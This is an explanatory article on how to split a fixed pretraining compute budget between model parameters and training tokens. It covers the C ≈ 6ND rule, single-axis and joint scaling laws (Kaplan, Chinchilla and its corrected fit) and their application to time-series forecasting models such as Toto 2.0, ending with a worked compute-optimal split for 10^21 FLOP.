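# Dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and training data when one resource is limited

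## What does it mean to divide a compute budget between model size and data?

Training a neural network means adjusting a large set of numbers, its parameters, until the network predicts its training data well. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and D is the number of tokens a model processes during training. A larger model does more arithmetic per token, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Developers usually make this choice using a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and then use to predict the results of new runs.

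For a sense of the units, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens (about 1.4 tokens per word). Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters.

The developer spends the budget to get a low loss, meaning a low average prediction error on data held out from training. The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one quarter, the error is ln 4, about 1.39; if it was one, the error is zero. Some writers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss (4 in the first example), which Pachocki (2026) notes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* is an equivalent measure. The largest developers still use loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent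 acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out set of the company's own code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict raw data. This measure does not cover the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. The budget discussed here is the pretraining budget.

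Loss falls as N or D grows, with diminishing returns. Over a wide range the decline follows a power law:

L(X) = E + A · X^(−α)

X is the resource being scaled, A and α are fitted constants, and E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Each tenfold increase in X multiplies the part of the loss above E by the same factor, 10^(−α). Kaplan and colleagues used a version of the formula without E and found an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, so doubling the model's size multiplied the loss by 0.95. At that rate, halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. A single exponent fits only the range between two flat stretches, which Zhao and Ren (2026) describe in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. One is at very small amounts of data, where a model can do little better than a best guess, and the other is near E.

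### Where the factor of 6 comes from

Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For most models a short rule gives it closely enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter when the model processes one token in training. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, the parameter is multiplied by an incoming number and the product is added to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training program works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. This takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size. One gives the gradient for the layer's own parameters, and the other gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the program needs to continue to the previous layer. Each multiplication takes two operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes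 four and the total is six. The count doesn't depend on language, and *TESSERA v2* (2026) goes through the same steps for a model of Earth-observation data.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens of its input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignored attention because it usually took less than 10% of the total compute. That share grows with the length of the input. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, the ratio of attention compute to all other compute is about the input length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width (the number of values it holds for each token). With a width of about 8,000, attention uses as much compute as everything else only when the input reaches around 64,000 tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for each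 token, N in the rule means the active parameters.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and processed about 300 billion tokens, so the rule puts its training at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Take a budget about 300 times smaller, C = 10^21. Dividing by 6N gives the number of tokens that the developer can afford at each size:

| Parameters (N) | Affordable training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
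| 100 million | 1.67 trillion | about 16,700 |
| 1 billion | 167 billion | 167 |
| 10 billion | 16.7 billion | 1.7 |

All three runs use the same compute, but their losses will differ. The smallest model is likely to run out of capacity long before it runs out of tokens. Zhao and Ren's plots for Pythia, a family of public language models, show the loss of the small models leveling off as tokens accumulate, while the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model keeps falling. The 10-billion-parameter model has spare capacity but little data, although GPT-3 had the same ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter. The compute-optimal split, the pair of N and D with the lowest predicted loss for the given C, lies between the extremes (near 3 billion parameters here, assuming a common calibration of 20 tokens per parameter). Finding it requires both the rule that relates C to N and D and a joint law, a formula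 for loss in which N and D vary together.

### Unique tokens and processed tokens

D is the number of tokens processed, which may be many more than the developer has. Suppose the developer in the table has 16.7 billion distinct tokens. To use up the compute budget, the 10-billion-parameter model would need one pass, or epoch, through them, the 1-billion-parameter model would need ten, and the smallest model would need a hundred. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) writes this as D = U × the number of epochs, where U is the number of unique tokens, and points out that the standard laws treat D fresh tokens and D tokens from repeated passes as the same. Both take the same compute, but the hundredth pass over a document may not improve the model as much as the first.

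Published work does not use "data" consistently. Zhao and Ren warn that the data axis of a fitted curve may record unique examples, processed tokens or epochs, and that a reader has to know which before using the curve to allocate a budget. Kaplan and colleagues, for instance, define D as the size of the dataset, but calculate compute, C, from the batch size times the number of updates, which is a count of processed tokens.

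### Forecasting models and their units

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as hourly electricity demand, daily sales or the load on a server. Forecasters have traditionally built a separate model for each task. A time series foundation model is trained on many series from many fields so that it can forecast new series without further training. In *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) assembled a training corpus for such models from 39 datasets in transport, energy, climate, health and other domains. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) trained a family of five such models, with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on synthetic series and on monitoring data from the internal systems of the software company Datadog.

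Toto 2.0 trains on stretches of 4,096 time steps. It cuts each stretch into 128 patches of 32 consecutive steps and treats each patch as one token, much as a language model treats a fragment of a word. To make a forecast, the program appends blank patches to the known history, and the model fills them all in a single pass. It predicts nine quantiles for each future step, which give the user a spread of likely values.

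A forecasting model also has a context length, T, which is the number of past steps it receives, and a forecast horizon, H, which is the number of future steps it has to predict. With hourly data, a context of 4,096 steps covers about 170 days, and a forecast for the coming week has a horizon of 168 steps, which takes six patches. Language models also have a context length (1,024 tokens in most of the runs by Kaplan and colleagues), but they are usually trained to predict the next token, so the horizon is mostly a forecasting variable.

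Patches exist largely to save compute. Toto 2.0 turns a 4,096-step history into 128 tokens, whereas feeding it in point by point would take 4,096. Patches also make it easy to compare budgets incorrectly, because forecasting papers tend to state the amount of data in time points. Khwaja and colleagues report 5.04 trillion data points for their three largest models, a figure that includes repeats because it is the product of batch size, series per sample, context length and number of updates. At 32 points per patch, that is about 157 billion patches. The model computes on patches, so D in C ≈ 6ND should be the patch count, which gives about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP for the 2.5-billion-parameter model, not far above the example budget. Using time points would overstate the compute 32-fold.

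The patch size is also a design choice. The previous version of Toto used patches of 64 steps, which would turn the same recordings into half as many tokens. A ratio of tokens to parameters borrowed from language modelling is therefore ambiguous in forecasting without a stated patch size. Even then, a patch of 32 sensor readings may carry a different amount of information from a fragment of a word.

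### What can run short

Scaling laws usually assume that compute is the limiting resource, and often it is. But the best way to use compute depends on what else is scarce. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) argues this by separating the case where text is plentiful from the case where extra compute allows only more passes over the same text.

Unique data is the second constraint. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, and expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Forecasting models can run short of data at far smaller scales. The corpus of Yao and colleagues holds about 17 billion time points, or roughly half a billion tokens, since they also used patches of 32. Even the 10-billion-parameter model in the table, which needs the least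 data, would have to pass over that corpus about 32 times to use its compute budget.

Memory and expected use sometimes limit the developer's choice of N. The parameters have to fit in the memory of the machine that runs the model, and the finished model takes about 2N operations to process each token. A developer who expects heavy use may therefore accept a worse split of the training budget to get a smaller model. Zhao and Ren give the example of Llama 3, whose 8-billion-parameter version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. Khwaja and colleagues recommend their 4-million-parameter model for edge deployment, where forecasting runs on modest hardware close to the source of the data.

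Training time can also be limited. The research group Epoch AI found that the duration of the largest language-model training runs had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and calculated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake a longer run. If the trend continues, the largest runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. A time limit differs from a compute limit because more chips can deliver the same C in fewer days.

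### The question that Yao and colleagues left open

Yao and colleagues fitted separate power laws for parameters, compute and data in forecasting models. They acknowledge that studying each factor independently, "assuming other factors were unlimited", is a weakness. They suggest that future work develop a unified model of how the factors relate, which could guide how to allocate resources when one is limited. They add that a forecasting model's performance also varies with context length and forecast horizon, and leave both for future work.

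A single-axis law describes how the result changes as one resource varies, assuming the others don't limit it. A planner with a fixed budget is never in that situation, because at fixed C, every increase in N takes tokens away from D. The planner needs to know how much a larger model still helps when it is trained on less data, which depends on the interaction between N and D. Separate curves for N and D, each measured with the other in ample supply, do not capture that interaction.

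In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a joint scaling law for language models that covers model size and dataset size. For forecasting, *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines model size, context length and forecast horizon in one formula, fitted to 21 trained models on 23 tasks. The formula has no term for training data or compute, so a developer cannot use it to divide a training budget.

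## What do scaling laws fitted to one resource at a time tell a planner?

A scaling law fitted to one resource is enough for a developer who has spare data and compute and only wants to know whether a larger model is worth training. The main laws of this kind for forecasting come from two sets of experiments published in 2024. One group also tried to derive a rule from its separate curves for how data should grow with model size.

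### Two sets of separate curves

For *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*, Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024) assembled about 8 billion time points from 38 sources, mostly energy demand in buildings, audio recordings, climate and traffic. They trained models of about 1,000 to 100 million parameters with a context length of 256 points. Each time point was one token, since these models did not use patches. A run made 100,000 updates on batches of 512 segments, or roughly two passes over the full dataset.

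For the model-size curve, they trained every model on the full dataset and recorded its lowest test loss. For the data curve, they trained a model of about 20 million parameters on random subsets of the dataset, keeping each source's share of the total the same. When they used subsets that changed the mixture, they found no clear trend. For the compute curve, they took the lowest loss any model reached after a given number of operations.

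They fitted a power law without an irreducible loss to each curve, using three measures of error. Log-likelihood loss is the counterpart of the loss used in language modelling. Mean squared error (MSE) scores a single best guess, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores the whole spread of predicted values. Lower is better on all three. The fitted exponents were:

| Resource | Log-likelihood | MSE | CRPS |
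|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.151 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| Training compute | 0.101 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Dataset size | 0.188 | 0.062 | 0.027 |

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the MSE by 0.97, so halving it through size alone would take about 15 million times as many parameters. The log-likelihood exponents look much better, but they depend partly on a constant of 2 that Edwards and colleagues added to every loss before fitting. They added it because log-likelihood loss can be negative for continuous values, which a power law cannot represent, and they note that a different constant can change the slope. All the curves describe next-step prediction on held-out series from the same 38 sources, so they give no direct evidence about new kinds of data or longer forecasts.

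Yao and colleagues covered the same range of model sizes with about twice as much data. They kept only series with a high signal-to-noise ratio, so their corpus is easier to predict than most real data. For the data curve, they cut subsets of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion points from the full corpus, keeping the mix of domains similar, and trained models they describe as having 1 billion parameters. They tested every model on a 5% sample held back from the training corpus (in-distribution) and on public benchmark series that the corpus did not include (out-of-distribution).

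Measured by log-likelihood, performance was worse on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) series than on familiar (in-distribution) ones, but it improved at about the same rate as models grew. More data improved log-likelihood more on familiar series. Measured by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average error as a share of the true value, forecasts for unfamiliar series improved more with every resource. Doubling the dataset reduced MAPE to about 90% of its previous value on unfamiliar series but only to about 97% on familiar ones, corresponding to exponents of about 0.15 and 0.04. The apparent value of more data therefore depends heavily on which series a developer expects to forecast and how the developer scores the model.

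The slopes also changed with the model's design. Yao and colleagues retrained two published designs, Moirai and Chronos, on their own corpus. Moirai beat their plain model on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the plain model overtook it as both grew. On unfamiliar series, the pretrained models beat exponential smoothing, a classical method that needs no pretraining, only when they had about 3 million parameters or more.

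A developer whose model, corpus and test data resemble those in one of these studies can use its curves directly. For example, a developer with a large model and 1 billion varied time points can expect that collecting another billion will cut MAPE on unfamiliar series by roughly a tenth, as long as the new data preserve the mixture. This helps in deciding whether to pay for more data, but not in deciding whether to spend the money on a larger model instead.

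### From two exponents to one rule

Yao and colleagues tried to answer that question by comparing the slopes of two curves. Their fits have the form

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α_N and L(D) = (D_c / D)^α_D

where N_c and D_c are fitted constants. Suppose a developer makes the model k times larger. The loss on the parameter curve then falls by the factor k^(−α_N). If the dataset stays the same, data will at some point become the bottleneck. To prevent this, the developer can increase the dataset by a factor m that lowers the data curve by the same proportion:

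m^(−α_D) = k^(−α_N), and so m = k^(α_N / α_D)

Yao and colleagues put the ratio of the exponents at about 0.8, which gives D ∝ N^0.8. A model twice as large therefore needs 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as much data. A model ten times as large needs 6.3 times as much, so data points per parameter fall by more than a third.

If D were also the amount of data processed in training, compute would grow as N × N^0.8 = N^1.8. A developer with 100 times more compute would then train a model about 13 times larger on about 8 times as much data. This fits their advice to put extra compute into model size before longer training.

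They also conclude that a larger model brings more benefit than more data, which is harder to reconcile with the exponents. A ratio of 0.8 means α_D is larger than α_N, so doubling the dataset lowers the loss more than doubling the model does. Because each doubling of the data has a larger effect, the data can grow less and still keep pace, so the model gets the larger share of the growth.

The exponents from Edwards and colleagues' experiments give the same ratio on log-likelihood (0.151 / 0.188 = 0.80), but the ratio is 0.68 on MSE and 1.33 on CRPS. For a model ten times larger, the rule would call for 6.3 times as much data by log-likelihood, 4.8 times by MSE and about 21 times by CRPS. On CRPS, data should therefore grow faster than the model, the opposite of what Yao and colleagues recommend. All three ratios describe the same set of models, so the agreement at 0.80 is weaker support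 than it looks.

### The missing constant

The same exponent follows from a joint law in which the contributions of model size and data add up:

L = E + A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

Minimizing this loss for a fixed C = 6ND gives

D = (βB / αA)^(1/β) · N^(α/β)

The exponent of N is again the ratio of the two slopes. If the contributions add and both slopes are right, the rule of Yao and colleagues correctly gives how data should grow with model size along the compute-optimal split. It doesn't give the constant factor, which depends on A and B. For a given model, D ∝ N^0.8 is as consistent with 10 data points per parameter as with 1,000. A developer who already has a well-balanced small model could scale it up using the exponent alone, but couldn't use the rule to find that first model.

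Taking A and B from the two separate curves counts some of the loss twice, because each curve records the whole loss, including whatever the other resource and the irreducible loss contribute. In the fits by Edwards and colleagues, both curves describe nearly the same training run at 20 million parameters and 8 billion points. The parameter curve gives an MSE of about 0.075 there, and the data curve about 0.068. Adding them as if they were the two terms of a joint law gives 0.143, about twice what either curve gives.

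A planner who treated the curves as the two terms anyway, with E set to zero, would get absurd advice. The compute-optimal dataset for a model with 100 million parameters would be nearly 30 billion points by log-likelihood, about 2.7 trillion by MSE and under a million by CRPS. The formula is unstable because it raises the ratio of the fitted constants, B/A, to the power 1/β. With β = 0.062, that power is about 16, so a twofold error in the ratio changes the recommended dataset size by a factor of about 70,000.

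Separate curves also leave the addition itself untested. Edwards and colleagues varied model size with the full dataset and varied the dataset with one model size. Neither curve includes a small model trained on a small dataset, which is where different joint laws would disagree. Suppose that the contributions multiply instead:

L = K · N^(−α) · D^(−β)

This law also produces a straight power law along each axis, with the same slopes, so it would fit the two curves just as well. But it would imply a completely different split of compute. With β larger than α, moving compute from the model to the data would always lower the loss, so the best model for any budget would be the smallest one available. That is implausible far outside the measured range, but the separate curves cannot rule it out inside the range.

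The compute experiments contain some of the missing information, since they record the loss of models of many sizes at many points during training. Both groups fitted a curve only to the best loss at each level of compute. A developer who already knows the right model size can use that curve to predict the loss for a given budget.

### Unique data on one axis, processed data on the other

The data and compute curves count data differently, which would be a problem even if the constant were well determined. The data curve of Yao and colleagues counts the unique time points in each subset. Their compute formula, C = 6NBS, multiplies model size N by the batch size B and the number of updates S, so it counts processed data. In the budget equation, the data curve varies U and the compute curve varies D.

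The standard training schedule was 100,000 updates with 128 segments each, or 12.8 million segments. On the subset of 10 million points, a model on that schedule would process the same points many times. On the full corpus, it would process far more fresh data in the same number of updates, so a larger dataset requires no additional compute in this design. The exponent α_D therefore describes the benefit of replacing repeated data with fresh data at a given length of training. A developer dividing a compute budget needs to know the benefit of training longer, which may differ.

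The data curve of Edwards and colleagues has the same limitation. They stopped each run once the test loss no longer improved, so a small dataset could also mean a shorter run. Yao and colleagues also use different measures of loss for their two curves. They report the lowest loss each model reached for model size, but the average of the evaluations made during training for data. That average includes the high losses early in a run, so the ratio of 0.8 compares the slopes of two different quantities.

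D ∝ N^0.8 is still a reasonable first guess for how much more unique data a team will need for a much larger model. Under this rule, the data requirement grows slightly less than proportionally with model size. But the rule is a poor guide to how many training tokens that model should process.

### What Toto 2.0 adds

The models in both 2024 studies were small by the standards of 2026. Toto 2.0, Datadog's family of forecasting models, extends the range to 2.5 billion parameters with a single training recipe. The table shows its published data counts, converted into patches of 32 points, alongside results on BOOM, Datadog's benchmark of monitoring data. The rank is a model's average position by CRPS among the compared models, so lower is better.

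| Parameters | Time points processed | Patches | Patches per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | BOOM rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 3.40 trillion | 106 billion | about 27,000 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 7.17 |
| 22 million | 3.40 trillion | 106 billion | about 4,800 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 5.53 |
| 313 million | 5.04 trillion | 157 billion | about 500 | 3.0 × 10^20 | 4.26 |
| 1 billion | 5.04 trillion | 157 billion | 157 | 9.4 × 10^20 | 3.96 |
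| 2.5 billion | 5.04 trillion | 157 billion | 63 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 3.88 |

Every step up in size improved the rank on BOOM and on GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark of 97 tasks, where the four largest models had CRPS ranks of 26.8, 21.4, 21.1 and 20.3. But on TIME, a benchmark that uses fresh datasets to avoid overlap with training data, the 313-million-parameter model ranked slightly ahead of the 1-billion-parameter model. It also had the best mean absolute scaled error (MASE, the error relative to that of a simple baseline forecast) in the family, while the 2.5-billion-parameter model led on the other measures. Khwaja and colleagues did not train the models on public forecasting data, so the gains on GIFT-Eval and TIME are unlikely to come from larger models memorizing benchmark series.

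This is good evidence that forecasting models can improve with size over a wide range, but it does not show that 2.5 billion parameters and 157 billion patches were the best use of 2.4 × 10^21 operations. The three largest models processed the same amount of data, so each larger model also used more compute. Under the additive law, the term A · N^(−α) shrinks as N grows, whatever the value of D, so the larger models would have done better even if all three had received far too little data or far too much.

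Testing the split would require models of different sizes trained with equal compute, and the family contains none. With the compute used for its largest model, which has 2.5 billion parameters, Datadog could have trained the 1-billion-parameter model on about 390 billion patches, or the 313-million-parameter model on about 1.3 trillion. If either had beaten the largest model, that would have shown the largest model was too large for its compute budget. A smaller model might have won, since going from 313 million to 2.5 billion parameters took eight times the compute and improved the BOOM rank by only 0.38. That gain is also hard to convert into a loss, because ranks depend on which other models are in the comparison.

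Khwaja and colleagues report that the two smallest models had converged after 400,000 updates, while the other three were still improving and were trained for 600,500. This suggests that at 4,800 patches per parameter, further training would have helped little and a larger model was the better use of compute. At 63 patches per parameter, both a larger model and a longer run might have helped.

The effect of size also appears in forecasting models that don't use Datadog's recipe. Dai and colleagues fitted their formula for model size, context length and forecast horizon to 16 models from other families, then used it to predict how the error of the Toto 2.0 models would change with size. Averaged over horizons, the predictions were off by 1.1% with a context of 2,048 steps and by 1.5% with 4,096. The effect is weak, however. With a context of 4,096 steps, the version fitted to all 21 models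 implies that doubling the number of parameters lowers the error by about 1%, and that going from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters lowers it by about 9%.

### Why other studies found no gain from size

Several studies have reached the opposite conclusion, that larger forecasting models bring little or no benefit. Insufficient training, small datasets and poor tuning could each produce that result, and the published experiments can distinguish between some of these explanations.

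In the most striking case, differences in training length explain much of the apparent effect of model size. In *TailDART*, Chiang and Cambria (2026) built a compact model for financial forecasting and measured its loss at sizes from 0.5 million to 10 million parameters. The loss fell to about −0.43 at 2.6 million parameters, then rose to −0.24 at 10 million. But they capped every model at 3 × 10^16 operations, so larger models had to process less data. By C = 6ND, the 2.6-million-parameter model could process about 1.9 billion tokens, or 740 per parameter, while the 10-million-parameter model could process only 500 million, or 50 per parameter. Chiang and Cambria acknowledge that the larger models may have had too little training.

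An additive joint law predicts a U-shaped curve under fixed compute, and researchers look for this shape to find a compute-optimal split. The result therefore doesn't contradict Toto 2.0, where compute rose with model size. It also gives an estimate of the best model size for one particular budget, which the separate curves don't provide.

The curve also does not show that noisy markets favour small models. The models in the scaling experiment trained on 21 public datasets, 17 of which cover energy, transport or weather. In a separate comparison on financial returns, three larger models from other groups were more accurate than TailDART. On daily data, TailDART's MASE was 0.859, compared with 0.825 for a version of Moirai with 117 million parameters, 0.819 for a version of Chronos with 8 million and 0.798 for Sundial, which has 128 million. TailDART's clear advantage was speed, as it took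 about a tenth as long as Sundial to produce a forecast.

Other studies used datasets that were too small to answer the question. *Does Scaling Law Apply in Time Series Forecasting?* (Li, Chen and Tang, 2025) compared a linear model with ten larger designs on seven standard datasets. The linear model has fewer than 200,000 parameters even at its longest forecast horizon, and it gave the best result in 71% of the settings. Each model was trained from scratch on one dataset at a time, for at most ten epochs. Four of the seven datasets are electricity-transformer measurements with between about 120,000 and 490,000 observations each. On data this scarce, the data term of a joint law is large, and adding parameters cannot reduce it. The experiment is a reason to doubt that a larger model will help on a single small dataset, but it does not bear on pretraining over many series.

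In *The Few Govern the Many*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the role of data more directly. They trained forecasting models of 85 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were often no better, or worse. They then trained on 20% to 100% of each dataset. More data helped small and large models alike, and the gap between them did not close, so they concluded that data volume was not the cause. But the largest of these datasets has 15 million observations, less than one for every hundred parameters of the largest model, and every run was still short of data after the fivefold increase. They also report the effect with pooled data of up to 6 billion observations, but that is only 3.5 per parameter for the largest model. By comparison, the largest model of Edwards and colleagues had about 80 unique points per parameter, and the largest Toto 2.0 model processed about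 2,000, including repeats.

Another of their findings is harder to attribute to small datasets. Qiu and colleagues removed layers from eight published models, including four forecasting models pretrained on between 100 billion and 1 trillion observations. Keeping fewer than 30% of the layers gave similar or better accuracy in over 95% of the tasks. If most layers contribute so little, the parameter count N overstates the capacity these models use, and a scaling curve plotted against N will be flatter than it could be. That would suggest a problem with architecture or optimization.

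Tuning can reverse a comparison between model sizes. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, has a best value that depends on model size. Edwards and colleagues found that a small model could beat a larger one whose learning rate was too high or too low, so they chose the rate separately for each size. Khwaja and colleagues used u-μP, which rescales a network so that the best learning rate stays the same as its layers get wider. They tuned a 10-million-parameter model and transferred its settings to all five sizes. Chiang and Cambria used one learning rate throughout and acknowledge that better tuning of the larger models could move the minimum of their curve.

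A shared learning rate doesn't always hide the benefit of size. Yao and colleagues used the same maximum rate for all their models and still saw steady gains over five orders of magnitude. But the shared rate may have flattened the curve. If poor tuning hurt their larger models, the true α_N is higher than the fitted one, and a larger model would need more data than D ∝ N^0.8 suggests.

*Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance levels off as the number of parameters rises, in models trained on 36 million series with about 295 billion observations. The best model is more accurate than the largest model of the previous generation and a thirtieth of its size, but it also has a different architecture, training objective and dataset, so that comparison doesn't isolate size. The plateau within the new generation is more informative, though neither short training nor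 scarce data is an obvious explanation for it. The recipe uses 100,000 updates with batches of 256, or 25.6 million samples, which is fewer than the number of series in the corpus. If the larger versions followed the same schedule, they may have stopped too early to benefit from their size. Toto 2.0's larger models were still improving after 400,000 updates. *Moirai 2.0* suggests scaling up the data as the next step.

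The effect may also be too small for such comparisons to detect. *EIDOS* (2026) compares three versions of a forecasting model with 12.7 million to 91.7 million parameters. The largest had the best MASE, the smallest had the best CRPS, and the differences were modest. Over that sevenfold range, the formula of Dai and colleagues predicts an improvement of only about 3% with a context of 4,096 steps. A slightly unsuitable learning rate or a different selection of test series could easily hide a gain that small. To distinguish a true plateau from a hidden gain, researchers would need models that span a much wider range, each tuned separately and trained until its loss stops falling.

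## How can model size and data be joined in one formula?

To fit a joint law, researchers need training runs that vary both model size and data, including small models trained on a lot of data and large models trained on little. The published laws differ mainly in how they combine the loss caused by limited model size with the loss caused by limited data.

### Kaplan's two formulas

Kaplan and colleagues began with a single-axis law for parameters and another for data, then merged them:

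L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

N_c and D_c are fitted constants, α_N is about 0.076 and α_D is about 0.095. The formula reduces to the law for parameters when data is unlimited, because the second term disappears, and to the law for data when model size is unlimited, because the first term disappears. When both are limited, the two terms are added inside the bracket and their sum is raised to the outer power. According to the fit, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty.

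This formula does not say how to divide a compute budget, because D is the size of the dataset and each run stopped when the test loss no longer improved. For the budget question, Kaplan and colleagues used a different formula:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (S_c / S)^α_S

S is the number of updates, adjusted for batch size, and α_S is about 0.76. This formula adds the two terms. They concluded from it and their measurements that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

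### The additive law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer with the additive law introduced earlier, taking D as the number of processed tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

Researchers often call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their advice. Its three terms are the irreducible loss E, the extra loss of a perfectly trained model that has only N parameters, and the further loss from stopping training after a finite number of tokens.

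Any loss can be split into these three parts without further assumptions. The third part could depend on N as well as D, since a large model and a small one may fall short of their own best performance by different amounts after the same training. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that it depends on D alone, arguing that the convergence rate of this kind of training should not depend on the number of parameters.

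"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) estimated the best split in three ways, using over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The first method took the lowest loss any model reached at each level of compute. The second fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and found the bottom of each U-shaped curve of loss against model size. Neither method relies on the additive law, and both gave a best model size that grows roughly as C^0.5. The third method fitted the additive law to all the final losses and gave C^0.46.

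To test the result, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Later studies traced the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues largely to details such as how parameters were counted and how the optimizer was tuned.

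The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for the additive law were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that these constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, used about 20. They recovered the results of 245 runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published plot, set aside five outliers, and fitted the law again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication had made the errors worse. The corrected law is:

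L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 · N^(−0.3478) + 2085.43 · D^(−0.3658)

Some of these constants are very uncertain. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value. But B and β can change together with little effect on the fitted curve. The most important quantity for planning, the exponent that relates optimal model size to compute, is much more certain, at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.02. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds that the original advice holds under a range of changes to the analysis.

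### Deriving the compute-optimal split

Substituting D = C / (6N) into the additive law gives the loss as a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A · N^(−α) + B · (6N / C)^β

The second term falls as the model grows, and the third rises because the developer can afford fewer tokens. At the lowest point the slope is zero:

−αA · N^(−α−1) + βB · (6 / C)^β · N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple balance:

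αA · N^(−α) = βB · D^(−β)

At the best split, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as training on 1% fewer tokens raises it. There is only one such point, as Zhao and Ren show, since the loss is a U-shaped (convex) function of log N. Solving for N and D gives the split:

N = G · (C / 6)^(β / (α+β))

D = (1 / G) · (C / 6)^(α / (α+β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α+β))

The exponent for model size has β in its numerator because a larger β makes the third term fall faster as data grows. A modest increase in data is then enough to keep that term in balance with the model-size term, which leaves more of the added compute for a larger model. When α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every budget.

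Putting the split back into the law shows how the loss falls when a developer always spends compute in the best way:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ / (α+β)

Equivalently, 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β. The exponent for compute is smaller than either of the others because compute has to be divided between parameters and tokens. With the corrected constants it is 0.178, so halving the loss above E takes about 49 times as much compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) proves the same connection for a law that predicts how often models solve mathematics problems. The law in compute alone is the lower edge of the law in parameters and tokens.

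The relation can also be used to check curves that were fitted separately. In forecasting, the log-likelihood exponents that Edwards and colleagues found for parameters and data imply a compute exponent of 0.084, but they measured 0.101. For CRPS, the implied exponent is 0.015 and the measured one is 0.028. Some mismatch is expected because their fits leave out E and their data curve counts unique points, but a planner could not have worked out the compute curve from the other two.

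### A budget of 10^21 operations

With the corrected constants, αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9. Their ratio is 0.220, and raising it to the power 1/0.7136 gives G ≈ 0.120. C / 6 is 1.67 × 10^20, and raising it to the power 0.5126 gives about 2.32 × 10^10. Multiplying this by G gives a best model size of about 2.78 billion parameters. The budget is enough to train it on 60.0 billion tokens, or 21.6 per parameter. The table compares this split with others that use the same compute.

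| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited model size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.67 trillion | 0.796 | 0.071 | 2.683 |
| 1 billion | 167 billion | 0.357 | 0.164 | 2.338 |
| 1.39 billion | 120 billion | 0.319 | 0.185 | 2.320 |
| 2.78 billion | 60 billion | 0.250 | 0.238 | 2.306 |
| 5.56 billion | 30 billion | 0.197 | 0.307 | 2.321 |
| 10 billion | 16.7 billion | 0.160 | 0.380 | 2.358 |

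The loss is flat near the minimum. A model half or twice the best size has a loss only 0.015 higher. If the size is wrong by a factor of four, the loss is about 0.06 higher. This increase is four times as large because, near the minimum, it grows with the square of the error in log N.

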